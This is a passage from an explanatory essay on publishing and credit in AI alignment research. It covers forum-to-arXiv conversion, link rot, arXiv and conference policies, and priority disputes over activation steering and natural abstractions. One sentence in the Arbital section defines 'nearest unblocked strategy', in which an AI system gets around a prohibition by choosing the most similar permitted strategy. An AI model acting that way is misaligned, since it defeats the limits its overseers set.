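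The last remedy comes from mathematical logic, where André Nies of the University of Auckland edits the Logic Blog. Researchers use it to announce results, post proofs, get comments before submitting to a journal, and store results for later use. Contributors write in a shared folder, and after each year ends Nies puts the whole blog on arXiv as one document. *Logic Blog 2017* contains full proofs alongside open questions that eight researchers discussed at a retreat in Mexico. It also explains how to cite a single posting, with the contributor as author, Nies as editor, and the part and section numbers.

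Nies says that the blog "produces citations on Google Scholar" once it is on arXiv. This is probably true of the works the blog cites, since arXiv documents have ordinary reference lists. It is less clear that contributors benefit, because Google Scholar cannot treat several papers in one PDF as separate works. A citation of one contributor's theorem is therefore likely to go to the whole volume, which Nies edits. The compilation gives every posting a stable text and a public date, but the date can be late. The 2012 volume reached arXiv in February 2013, and the 2011 volume only in March 2014.

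An alignment version would need an editor willing to do this every year. It might also get posts onto arXiv that the moderators would reject individually, though nobody seems to have tried.

### Link rot and silent edits

A database record is of little use if its link no longer works. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein et al., 2014) examined more than a million web references in 3.5 million science, technology and medicine articles from 1997 to 2012. In one in five articles, and seven in ten of those that cited any web pages, readers could no longer recover all the cited pages as they had been at the time. For the web in general, *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 38 percent of a sample of pages from 2013 were gone ten years later.

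No study seems to have tested whether links from alignment papers to forum posts still work. They may have lasted better than average, because LessWrong is still running and has a staff. When its team replaced the site's software in 2017, it forwarded the old addresses to the new ones. This forwarding depends on the team still having money and interest. A DOI also depends on maintenance, since somebody must update the registered address when a document moves.

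A link can also still work after the cited page has changed. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones and colleagues (2016) took the same collection of articles and looked for archived copies of the cited pages from around the date of each article. They found suitable copies for only about 30 percent of the references. More than 75 percent of these copies differed from the live pages. Some of the changes were surely trivial, and the comparison cannot show how many affected the point an author had cited the page to support.

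Some writers deliberately keep revising their essays after publication. *About This Website*, Branwen's guide to gwern.net, describes the aim as stable essays that improve over time. This helps readers who want the best current version, but it makes ideas harder to date. Branwen's template sets the publication date tag to the date the essay was created, so a paragraph added four years later appears in Google Scholar under the original year. A reader could easily conclude that the idea in it is four years older than it is. Forum authors also correct and extend their posts, and not all of them note the changes.

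Anyone can save a page to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores the copy with the date and time. Someone who cites a post can save it on the day they read it and give the addresses of both the original and the archived copy in the reference entry. An author worried about priority can save a new post as soon as it appears. The copy proves that the text was public by that date, but it cannot prove that nobody had the idea earlier. Archives sometimes miss comments that load only after the rest of the page, so it helps to open the copy and check it.

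Bulk collections are a useful backup. Kirchner and colleagues' corpus preserves Alignment Forum posts as they stood in March 2022, so readers can compare those versions with the current ones. They took the posts from GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer that draws on LessWrong's own database and so offers less protection than its separate site may suggest.

### Arbital and other closed sites

Yudkowsky and several others started Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, in the mid-2010s. Yudkowsky wrote much of its section on AI alignment, which introduced terms that researchers still use. One example is "nearest unblocked strategy", for an AI system that gets around a prohibition by finding the most similar strategy that is still allowed. Work on the site stopped in 2017. It stayed online for years, but people could no longer log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

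Readers made their own copies in the meantime. The LessWrong user mesaoptimizer, for example, made e-books of the alignment section and of the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. These e-books preserve the text but do not repair links in papers that cite the original pages.

In February 2025, the LessWrong team announced that it had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public articles to LessWrong. It planned to redirect the old addresses to the new pages once Yudkowsky had approved the result. The articles survived because, after about eight years of neglect, a related organisation had both the staff and the motive to move them. An independent researcher's abandoned blog is unlikely to be rescued in this way.

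The Agent Foundations Forum dated from around 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. When the Alignment Forum replaced it, the team copied the old posts across, so they are now on a site that did not exist when they were written. Similarly, LessWrong opened in 2009 with posts that Yudkowsky had been writing since 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog with the economist Robin Hanson. This is why LessWrong has posts dated 2007. Citing one of them as "LessWrong, 2007" gives the right year for the text but names a site that opened two years later.

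## Turning a post into a paper

Rewriting a post as an arXiv paper avoids most problems with indexing and link rot, but it can take weeks and arXiv may still refuse the paper. Dual publication means releasing the same work as an informal post and as a preprint or reviewed paper. Which version appears first affects how much feedback the authors get, how early the idea is public and which version others cite.

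### The order of release

Suppose a fictional researcher, Ben Ortiz, posts his procedure for the false-deadline test on a forum and writes a paper later. The idea is public the same day, and readers can find mistakes before he builds a paper on them. But another group may miss the post and publish a paper with the same idea before he finishes his. Once his own paper is out, most people will probably cite it instead of the post.

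If a researcher writes the paper first and then summarises it in a post, there is one obvious document to cite, and forum readers still get a short version. But the comments arrive when he is reluctant to change the paper, and nobody outside his circle knows about the idea during the months of writing.

Releasing the post and the paper on the same day gives them the same date and lets the post open with a link to the paper and a suggested reference, but it delays the post until the paper is ready. Posting first probably helps most when an author's argument is half-formed, since someone with finished experiments has less to learn from early comments. Nobody seems to have compared how many citations work receives when the post comes first, when the paper comes first, and when both appear together.

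### The argument for arXiv

In late August 2022, a LessWrong post argued that many posts on the two forums should also be on arXiv, where people would find them through Google Scholar and newsletters that cover new preprints. Citations would accumulate and show up in search results, attracting more readers and then more citations. The post's author also thought an arXiv paper might establish the work more firmly as the writer's own. Otherwise, someone might extend a forum post slightly and claim all of it, on the grounds that posts don't count. The author was unsure about this and gave no example of it happening.

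The argument applied to research that would not look out of place on arXiv, not to most posts. That research included long conceptual reports like Joe Carlsmith's on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after its first release. The author expected a submission to take less than an hour if everything went well.

One commenter, who had worked as a research consultant summarising evidence for decision makers in industry and government, said these summaries almost always left out anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication repositories. Another, probably thinking of different readers, saw little benefit in turning a post into a paper apart from status, because a web search on an AI safety topic already brings up the forums and a web page is easier to read than a PDF.

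Several people suggested paying somebody to convert posts and submit them for their authors. An assistant can do the formatting, but arXiv tells established authors to endorse only newcomers who are submitting their own work. One commenter also suspected that an account that uploaded papers by many unrelated people might attract closer moderation.

### What conversion costs

The comments soon cast doubt on the one-hour estimate. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, said a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably does not belong on arXiv. He also recommended using the standard format of a machine learning conference and warned against annoying the moderators with automatic exports of blog posts.

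David Manheim, who had helped bring three pieces of forum work to arXiv, supplied most of the figures for time spent. Issa Rice, a coauthor on one of those pieces, had kept a log. The table lists these figures alongside the three refusals that other authors reported in the same thread.

| Work | Effort on the original | Effort on conversion | arXiv's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart taxonomy | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 on comments and discussion | About 100 hours | Accepted |
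| Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20 to 60 by Manheim | Accepted |
| Report of a project modelling AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of paid editing | Accepted |
| Nanda's grokking post, printed to PDF | Not reported | Very little | Refused |
| The same post in LaTeX | Not reported | About $200 for typesetting | Refused |
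| Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | Not reported | Hired help with conversion scripts | Refused |

In all three accepted cases, people spent dozens of hours rewriting or editing the text. In the refused cases, they seem to have mostly just changed the format. There were only six submissions, and Manheim worked on all three that succeeded, so experience with arXiv may explain part of the difference. Appearance alone does not explain it, because the risk report was accepted even though its diagrams were screenshots and it was not in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning authors use.

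Rice's conversion took at least four times as long as writing the post. Much of that time went into more writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered improvements. Manheim saw no such value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins.

Hendrycks's 300-hour figure is advice about which work deserves a preprint, and moderators do not seem to apply a similar threshold. Rice's paper took at most about 170 hours, not counting the reading and thinking behind it. Moderators also let through a paper by Manheim that had never been on the forum. In hindsight, it should not have been on arXiv, because it was poorly researched and other people's work had already superseded it.

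All of these estimates date from around 2022. Language models can now do much of the typesetting, restyling and reference formatting, so the same conversions would probably be much quicker today. Authors still have to check the output, because anyone who submits a paper containing unchecked text from a language model risks a year's suspension from arXiv, with invented references counting as evidence (CERN Courier, 2026). Invented references are a particular danger when converting a post, because the author has to turn links into a formal reference list and may be tempted to let a model fill in the details.

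### Neel Nanda's grokking post

In grokking, a small neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to answer unseen ones correctly. Neel Nanda, who had recently left Anthropic and was working independently, published an explanation of one case in mid-August 2022. Tom Lieberum had contributed to the early stages of the work.

Nanda had trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. By examining its weights, he found that the network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and combines the two rotations to get the answer. This mechanism grew steadily during training, well before performance on unseen examples jumped. The jump came once the network had largely removed what it had memorised.

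People read Nanda's work on grokking without a paper. By mid-October, the blogger dmm (2022), in *Grokking is (more or less) solved*, had credited him with a breakthrough. Nanda had claimed less, writing that he had reduced his confusion about grokking to a more general confusion about sudden changes during training.

Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, but the moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content that arXiv does not accept. Hendrycks reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, seemed to have a good impression of the analysis, and suggested that the formatting was largely to blame. Others agreed, since the post already had an introduction and a list of contributions, much like a paper. Nanda then paid someone to put it into LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason. He gave up for the time being and counted the episode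 as evidence against the claim that putting posts on arXiv is easy.

A heavily revised version, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), reached arXiv in January 2023. It lists three independent authors (Nanda, Lieberum and Jess Smith) and two from the University of California, Berkeley (Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt). The accepted version differed from the refused ones in content, authors and affiliations, and nobody outside arXiv can tell which of these differences mattered. One commenter in the 2022 thread thought moderators were hostile to independent researchers without a PhD, but Manheim had submitted papers without an affiliation and had no such trouble.

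Nanda and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR in 2023, where the programme listed it as a "top 25%" paper. The forum post now opens with a notice about the paper and ends with a reference entry for it, so an author who follows Nanda's instructions will cite the paper even after reading only the post. Citing the paper keeps the citations together, dates the work to 2023 instead of 2022, and shares the credit with three people whom the post does not list as contributors. Sharing credit with Chan seems fair, because Nanda later wrote that Chan did almost all the work of meeting academic conventions and was largely responsible for the clearer writing and experiments.

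The paper does not completely replace the post. Some of the speculation that Nanda found most interesting ended up in an appendix during revision, so someone who builds on those ideas could reasonably cite the post as well.

Less than a year after the preprint, the paper had more than 100 citations. Nanda discounted many of these because they were there only to show that the field of mechanistic interpretability exists. He preferred to ask how many papers would not have been written without it, and named several that he thought built substantially on its results. He also judged that less than half of the benefit to the field came from publishing at ICLR, and that going viral on Twitter did much more to make people aware of the work. This is one author's impression of an unusually popular paper, but it suggests that some of the citations came from people who had heard of the paper through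 Twitter.

### Steven Byrnes's series

Steven Byrnes hired someone to turn a series of forum posts introducing the safety of brain-like AI into a single PDF. ArXiv refused it without explanation. Byrnes was reluctant to speculate but listed some possible reasons: the document had one column and was not in LaTeX, its tone was casual, it had some funny pictures, and its subject crossed disciplines in an unusual way without much mathematics.

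Nanda had responded to refusal by rewriting the work with new coauthors. Byrnes instead put the PDF on the research platform OSF and was satisfied with that, which allowed the series to keep the features that make it approachable. The series does not appear in arXiv's daily listings, where many machine learning researchers look for new work. That may matter little for a long introduction aimed at newcomers, but it would matter more for an experimental result.

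### The Goodhart taxonomy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. On 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published a LessWrong post arguing that this happens in at least four ways.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law, which Garrabrant called regressional, can be explained with a line of algebra. If a measure *U* equals the true goal *V* plus random noise *X*, the option with the highest *U* tends to have a high *X* too, and so a lower *V* than *U* suggests. In the extremal kind, the usual relationship between measure and goal fails at extreme values. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. The causal kind occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. In the adversarial kind, other people manipulate the measure,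 as when aspiring players lie about their height.

Garrabrant added readers' suggestions to the post, including a comparison between basketball players and the tallest man from a commenter called Unnamed, and another commenter's condensed version, which became a quick reference. Manheim, who had already written about Goodhart's law on the blog Ribbonfarm, commented that he and Garrabrant should be in touch about formalising some of the post.

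Their paper was on arXiv by March 2018. Garrabrant wrote in MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2018), that Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy as a paper". Manheim recalled pushing for a paper and extending the post to cover points of disagreement. Their accounts are compatible, but they emphasised different contributions.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds finer distinctions to the post. It divides the extremal kind into cases where the model was too simple and cases where the underlying relationship changes. It distinguishes three causal effects by which variable someone intervenes on, and splits the adversarial kind by whether the other party already had different goals or was responding to an incentive. One example is the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which reportedly led people to breed them.

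The paper also credits the post clearly. It states that it expands on Garrabrant's earlier discussion, attributes the four categories to him, and lists the post in its references with his name and the exact date. The entry calls the site "Lesserwrong", its temporary name during a rebuild, but a reader can easily identify the source. Still, a citation of "Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018" puts Garrabrant second and gives the date as 2018 instead of 2017.

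Manheim reported that the paper received seven citations in its first year and 50 more by August 2022. That total of 57 is now more than four years old and must be well below the current one. It also doesn't show how many citations the conversion added, because some of the people who cited the paper might have cited the post if no paper had existed. Manheim still thought the extra exposure had been very worthwhile.

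### What arXiv accepts now

ArXiv asks for "topical and refereeable scientific contributions" in its *Submission Guidelines*. Its *Policies for specific content types* lists submissions that moderators typically turn away, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects and very short work. The list doesn't name blog posts, but many alignment posts are opinion pieces or research proposals. Even Nanda's post, which reported experiments, ended with a long list of future directions and an invitation to apply for an internship.

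Cornell University ran arXiv until July 2026, when arXiv became an independent nonprofit. Cornell's Greg Morrisett described the standard more loosely in an interview with FQxI, a foundation that funds physics research. He said that, to a first approximation, arXiv is likely to accept whatever "looks and smells like a scientific paper". This fits the advice Nanda received about formatting, although in his case LaTeX alone was not enough.

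Authors can appeal if arXiv refuses a paper, contrary to what one commenter in the 2022 thread believed. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, an author must submit the appeal, explain why the moderators should reconsider and describe the research in detail. Repeating the request without new information does not help. ArXiv may also require acceptance by a conventional journal before it considers an appeal.

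Before any of this, newcomers need an endorsement from someone who submitted enough papers in the relevant subject area between three months and five years ago. The endorser should either know the newcomer or look at the paper.

In 2022, participants in the LessWrong thread advised newcomers to use an academic email address, which was often enough to avoid having to ask for an endorsement. Since 21 January 2026, an academic address alone has not been enough. In mathematics, for example, *Math Endorsement* now requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper that a coauthor submitted for automatic endorsement. The new rule changes little for independent researchers, who have no institutional address and already had to ask an established author, but many university newcomers must now do the same.

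A rule for computer science affects conceptual alignment work more directly. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference. The Decoder reported that arXiv introduced the requirement after receiving a large number of such papers, many of them generated with AI. Neither kind was ever an official content type, but moderators had previously accepted some at their discretion. In a news report that MEXC republished, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper worried that the change might do the most harm to early-career researchers and people working on topics such as ethics.

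This weakens the 2022 argument for many of the posts it covered. Long reports on the risks of advanced AI often argue for a position or survey what others have written, so arXiv's moderators could now ask for proof of peer review. An author could still put such a report on arXiv after a conference accepts it, but would lose the speed that makes preprints attractive. Posts that report experiments or prove new theorems do not face this requirement.

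Other repositories can be a partial substitute. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit papers that the computer science rule excludes, and gives each paper a DOI immediately. Researchers without a university can use Zenodo or OSF instead.

### Conference rules on earlier posts

A public post generally does not disqualify a later paper at the main machine learning conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers but let authors make the same work public under their own names. The Association for Computational Linguistics used to bar authors from posting preprints under their own names for a period around the submission deadline and during review, but dropped that ban in early 2024.

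Dual submission rules bar authors from sending the same paper to two reviewed venues at once, or from submitting work that a journal or conference has already published. Preprints do not count as publication under these rules. Forum posts should not count either, since they have no reviewers, though conference rules seldom mention forums. Nanda's post, for example, was public under his name for months before the paper was presented at ICLR.

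Anonymous review affects how authors cite their own posts. Ortiz could not write "in our earlier post" in an anonymous submission, because a reviewer who followed the link would see his name. Authors usually cite the post in the third person instead, as in "Ortiz (2025) proposed a test with a false deadline." A reviewer who reads LessWrong may still guess who wrote the submission. If Ortiz leaves the post out to protect his anonymity, he needs to restore the reference in the final version, or readers will date his idea from the paper rather than the post.

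## Deciding who was first when a post and a paper overlap

People in a priority dispute often agree on the dates but disagree about which one counts. Depending on the rule, a comment, a preprint or a conference paper can come first, and nobody has the authority to choose one rule for the whole field.

### Four rules for priority

Researchers use at least four rules to decide who was first, often without stating them. Priority can go to the first public statement of an idea, the first arXiv paper, the first peer-reviewed paper or the first convincing demonstration. In a longer version of the invented chatbot example, each rule has a different winner. Ana, Ben Ortiz and Chen's group do the same things as before, and a student called Dev and a researcher called Farah also work on the false-deadline test.

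| Date | Event | First under which rule |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ana suggests the test in a forum comment | Public statement |
| June 2025 | Ben posts a full procedure | None |
| October 2025 | Dev puts a short preprint on arXiv, with 30 questions and one small model | arXiv paper |
| April 2026 | Chen's group puts a paper on arXiv, with several models and proper controls | Convincing demonstration |
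| July 2026 | Farah's group, which released no preprint, presents a small study at a conference | Reviewed paper |

Ben would win only if a public statement had to be detailed enough for someone else to use.

Crediting whoever first stated an idea publicly is closest to Merton's view that scientists come to own an idea by giving it away, and it rewards people for sharing early. But stating an idea takes little work, so someone who posted a hundred one-line suggestions a year would soon have a claim to much of the field.

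If priority goes to the earliest arXiv paper, the date is easy to check and the work has to be reasonably complete. But this rule also lets arXiv's moderators decide whose work is eligible, and it would date Nanda's work on grokking to 2023 instead of 2022.

Peer review at least means somebody has checked the work, but it is slow and depends partly on luck. Farah's group gets priority over Chen's only because it submitted earlier and its reviewers accepted the paper.

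The last rule credits the people who gave others a reason to believe the idea. Who gets credit then depends on who needs convincing, and the rule favours groups that can afford large experiments. Ana could not have tested several models with proper controls in her spare time.

Authors can avoid much of the conflict by saying what each person did first, but this doesn't help when a survey has room for only one name.

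### What the conferences count as earlier work

The large machine learning conferences have rules on contemporaneous work that determine which earlier research reviewers can hold against a submission. The conferences do not decide who was first, but their rules probably also influence what authors feel obliged to cite.

| Conference | Work counts as recent from | Older preprints | Older forum posts |
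|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 1 March 2026 | Prior work | Unclear |
| ICML 2026 | Two months before the deadline, so about 28 November 2025 | Prior work | Prior work, on a plain reading |
| ICLR 2026 | 24 July 2025 | Comparison optional | Comparison optional |

NeurIPS (2026) treats arXiv papers and published papers alike. Reviewers cannot reject a submission because of how it compares with a paper that appeared after the cut-off, but authors should cite and discuss such papers and, where feasible, compare results. This is stricter than the year before, when NeurIPS did not expect authors to compare their work with recent papers. Any paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work, however new it is.

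The NeurIPS rule covers "papers" and does not mention forum posts. A long post with experiments and a list of related work might count as a paper, but Ana's comment would not. The area chair, who oversees a group of submissions, settles difficult questions such as the date of publication.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* is worded more broadly. Authors need not discuss "works that have been made public" less than two months before the deadline, which suggests that they should discuss older ones if relevant. A forum post is a public work, so if Farah's group had submitted to ICML in January 2026, it should have discussed both Ben's post and Dev's preprint. ICML also requires authors to cite any work by others that they have used, which would cover even Ana's comment. These are the 2026 rules, and *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, has since announced changes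 to the review process.

ICLR requires authors to compare their work with a paper only if it was published at a peer-reviewed venue. Authors may be excused for not knowing about a paper that is only on arXiv, and reviewers may mention it but cannot reject a submission for leaving it out. The same must apply to forum posts, which have no more review than preprints. But ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite unreviewed work they know about, and the excuse is for not knowing, so it hardly applies to someone who read a post and didn't cite it.

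### The history of activation steering

Activation steering is the best-documented case in alignment research of overlap between a post and several papers. A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called activations, which each layer of the network updates. Steering adds a vector, which is another list of numbers, to the activations.

In the May 2023 post, Turner and colleagues worked with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They ran it on the word "Love", recorded the activations just before layer 6, and did the same for "Hate". They then subtracted the second set from the first, multiplied the result by five and added it to the activations for a new prompt:

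*new activations = old activations + 5 × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")*

The ordinary model continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult, and the steered one continued them with a compliment. In another test, a "wedding" vector made text about weddings easier for the model to predict without making unrelated text harder. But adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked badly, and the group searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model talk in French. The group said it had picked the best of three outputs for its examples.

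Several parts of the method were already familiar.

| Date | Work | Vector and how the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Word embeddings | Arithmetic on vectors for words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" |
| 2015–2016 | Image generators | A "smile" direction, added to the internal code for a face |
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | A vector found by optimisation, added to a language model's activations |
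| December 2022 | Task arithmetic | The change in a model's weights from extra training, added to or subtracted from the weights |
| March 2023 | Turner's group on a maze-solving network | A "cheese vector", subtracted from activations so that the network ignored the cheese |
| May 2023 | GPT-2-XL post | The difference in activations between two prompts |
| June 2023 | Inference-time intervention | Directions linked to truthful answers, added in selected parts of the network |
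| August 2023 | ActAdd paper | The method from the GPT-2-XL post |
| October 2023 | Representation engineering | The main direction of difference across many contrasting inputs |

Task arithmetic uses the same kind of subtraction as the GPT-2-XL post but applies it to a different object. Its authors train a copy of a model on some task, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and add or subtract the difference:

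*new weights = old weights + scale × (weights after training − weights before training)*

This changes the model's weights and requires training. Turner's group did not change them and needed only to run the model on two short prompts.

"Inference-Time Intervention" also changes activations, but it starts from labelled examples. It trains small classifiers to find the parts of the network that best separate true answers from false ones, then shifts the activations there. "Representation Engineering" collects activations for many inputs, such as instructions to be honest or to lie, and extracts the direction along which they differ most.

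The post claimed to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations without using optimisation to find the vectors. It acknowledged that others had already steered models by adding vectors. The wording was looser elsewhere in the post, and the summary called the technique a new way of interacting with language models.

Inference-time intervention was probably an independent discovery. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, which had a submission deadline in mid-May, only days after the post. That was hardly enough time to read the post, design a different method, run the experiments and write them up.

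The ActAdd paper reached arXiv on 20 August 2023. *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, a forum post announcing it, described the paper as a write-up of the GPT-2 work with "a few systematic tests" added. Under the arXiv rule, inference-time intervention therefore came before ActAdd, even though the original GPT-2 post predates it.

An arXiv date can also make a result look older than it is. The paper now called *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* first appeared on arXiv in August 2023, but its current abstract reports results on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in April 2024. Anyone using an arXiv record to settle priority has to open the version from the relevant date.

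### The dispute under the GPT-2-XL post

Dan Hendrycks, who comments on LessWrong as "Dan H", asked for a more thorough discussion of related work. He had searched the post for task arithmetic for many minutes before finding one sentence about it in a footnote. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he had counted about ten related works. Hendrycks had thought there were only two because he mistook a formatting break for the end of the related work section. One author later counted 14, some of which had originally been in footnotes, and the group reorganised the section.

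The misunderstanding left open Hendrycks's main question of how much the post added to task arithmetic. One reader had called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Hendrycks thought that if researchers with no special interest in existential risk had already published a similar idea, this would be evidence of how well forum readers recognise progress made elsewhere.

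Another commenter replied that the new method needed far less data and computation. They added that task arithmetic was not entirely new either, because users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting model weights since October 2022.

Hendrycks argued for arXiv dates in reply to this last point. He accepted that it was not obvious who had been first in every sense, since a paper takes months to write. But he said the usual standard was the date when a paper of normal length first appeared on arXiv, and by that standard the task arithmetic group was first. Otherwise, he said, there would be an arms race, with everyone "spamming snippets before doing careful, extensive science." He was defending an academic paper against informal work by hobbyists, but under the same rule Turner's method would date from August 2023 instead of May.

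The worry about snippets is reasonable, because if a paragraph were enough to claim an idea, researchers would have a reason to publish paragraphs and leave the experiments to others. An arXiv rule only partly prevents this, since people can split papers into small pieces too. ICML has tightened its rules against what it calls "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme. The worry doesn't apply well to the GPT-2-XL post, which was long, reported failures as well as successes, measured side effects and came with code.

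In reply to a further comment, one author said that their work was "very different" from task arithmetic. The post's new paragraph described task arithmetic as a "dual" version of their method that needs fine-tuning (further training of the model). The author also offered a clearer wording, which explicitly stated that task arithmetic changes weights while their method changes activations.

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who knew the academic literature well and still found it hard to tell how the two methods differed. The commenter agreed that the post cited work from most of the relevant areas, but saw all of it as variations on one idea: finding a direction and using it to control a model while it runs. Researchers can find the direction by averaging or by training, apply it to weights or activations, and work with images or text. The commenter thought Turner's group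 had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use, and repeated Hendrycks's request for experiments comparing the two approaches. At least one defender of the post agreed that they would be useful.

The authors seem right that they had not repeated task arithmetic, which requires training, unlike their method. But adding vectors to control a neural network does seem to have been an old idea, as the critics said, and a reader could have missed this. Neither point contradicts the post's narrow claim to have steered a language model this way without optimisation, and nobody in the exchange named an earlier example of that.

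A different defence was that posting on LessWrong is more like submitting to a journal than publishing in one, with the comments serving as reviews. This fairly describes what happened, since the authors revised the post in response. But the post's date should still count, since many journals print the date they received a manuscript, partly because it matters for priority.

### Credit for steering since then

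In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the bridge, then fixed the feature at a high value. Alex Turner then returned to the forum to "claim the points I earned here." He recalled that in January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work on a few mazes, he had given the technique a 60 percent chance of being a big deal for language models. He also thought researchers were not citing the maze and GPT-2 work enough.

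Turner's 60 percent estimate was for quickly removing or changing a language model's values without further training. He lowered it to 35 percent on 4 March 2023 and raised it to 65 percent on 9 March, partly because he had learned of related work. The published text includes these updates, so it cannot have been public before 9 March, and the January date rests on his own notes. Even so, the prediction was public two months before the GPT-2-XL post and more than a year before Golden Gate Claude. This is good evidence that he foresaw the method's importance, but not that he invented it.

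Turner supplied reference entries for the two arXiv papers but not for the posts. His claim depends on the posts' earlier dates, so a reader who follows his request will record the papers' later dates instead.

In 2025, Wehner and colleagues credited the initial work on activation steering to Turner's and Li's groups, but they called the field "representation engineering", the term in the title of the October 2023 paper. They mentioned "activation engineering", which Turner's group had coined that May, as an alternative. They wanted a name that also covered methods that change weights, so their choice was not a judgement about priority. Still, the name most closely associated with the field comes from the later group, which included Hendrycks.

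*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods with one another and with prompting. It lists seven works that steer models with fixed vectors, starting with "Zou et al., 2023; Li et al., 2024; Turner et al., 2024". By date of first release, the order should be Turner, Li, then Zou (the representation engineering paper). The years in the list suggest nearly the reverse because the two 2024 dates belong to later versions. This need not be intentional, since reference software usually fills in the year of whichever version the author saved.

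Wu and colleagues credit one of their main methods, difference-in-means, to a paper by Marks and Tegmark. It averages the activations for examples that contain a concept, does the same for examples that do not, and subtracts:

*steering vector = average activations with the concept − average activations without it*

With one example on each side, this is almost the same calculation as in the GPT-2-XL post. However, Turner's group matched the vectors to particular positions in the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues use the same vector at every position. Averaging over many examples is also an improvement if it removes accidental features of a single pair. Wu and colleagues call their way of applying the vector "simple activation addition" and give no source for the phrase. This may be an early case of what Merton called obliteration by incorporation, or they may have meant the phrase only as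 a literal description.

The rule about convincing demonstrations doesn't clearly settle who was first here, because researchers who disagree about whether steering works well are unlikely to agree on who first demonstrated it convincingly. Wu and colleagues found that prompting controlled the models' output better than every steering method they tried. Wehner and colleagues, who collected comparisons from many papers, concluded that steering tends to work better than prompting.

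### Natural abstractions and Platonic representations

Conceptual work is harder to compare because it has no procedure to check step by step. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, developed the natural abstraction hypothesis in posts on the forum LessWrong from about 2020. The forum's topic page, *Natural Abstraction*, quotes his two-part statement of the hypothesis from a 2021 post.

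The first part is about the world. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use. A tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only its temperature, its pressure and a few other quantities to predict how it will affect them. If *X* is the full state of the tank, *Z* is what happens across the room and *f(X)* is the short summary, the claim is roughly:

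*P(Z | X) ≈ P(Z | f(X))*

Once someone knows the summary, the remaining details hardly improve their predictions. The second part is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that abstraction was mostly about the structure of the world. He treated the claim that evolution or training produces minds that reflect this structure as a separate one.

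*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) starts from trained networks and argues that they represent data in increasingly similar ways and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points more similarly. For example, if a vision model places a photograph of a wolf closer to one of a dog than to one of a teapot, a language model should do the same with the captions.

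The second part of Wentworth's hypothesis is close to the Platonic hypothesis. Both say that different learning systems end up with similar internal models because they learn about the same world, and both appeal to selection pressures. But they are different ideas, because either could be true without the other. Large networks might agree on the distance between every pair of inputs while using concepts that no human would recognise, which would fit the Platonic hypothesis and contradict part of Wentworth's. Or every mind might have the concepts of temperature and pressure but disagree about which photographs are most alike. That would fit Wentworth's hypothesis, but the measurements that Huh and colleagues rely on would not show convergence.

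Wentworth publicly stated the shared part about three years before Huh and colleagues, so he has a strong claim to priority for it, but not for their measurements across vision and language models. He was also not the first to suggest that networks converge. Yixuan Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether different neural networks learn the same representations, and Huh and colleagues survey many other examples of convergence in their 2024 paper.

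Forum readers noticed the connection before the 2024 paper appeared. In 2023, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea posted links under the natural abstraction topic to several academic papers on convergence, including one about units that different vision models share and one about language models that organise concepts similarly to humans. This shows that people on the forum were reading the academic work, but it isn't evidence that the academics were reading the forum.

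Huh and colleagues say that Plato's idea of an ideal reality inspired their term, and they base their argument on results from machine learning, so they could plausibly have reached the hypothesis without Wentworth. Citing him would prove that they knew of his posts when they finished the paper, but the lack of a citation would not prove either that they had copied him or that they had never heard of him.

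### Telling copying, independent discovery and resemblance apart

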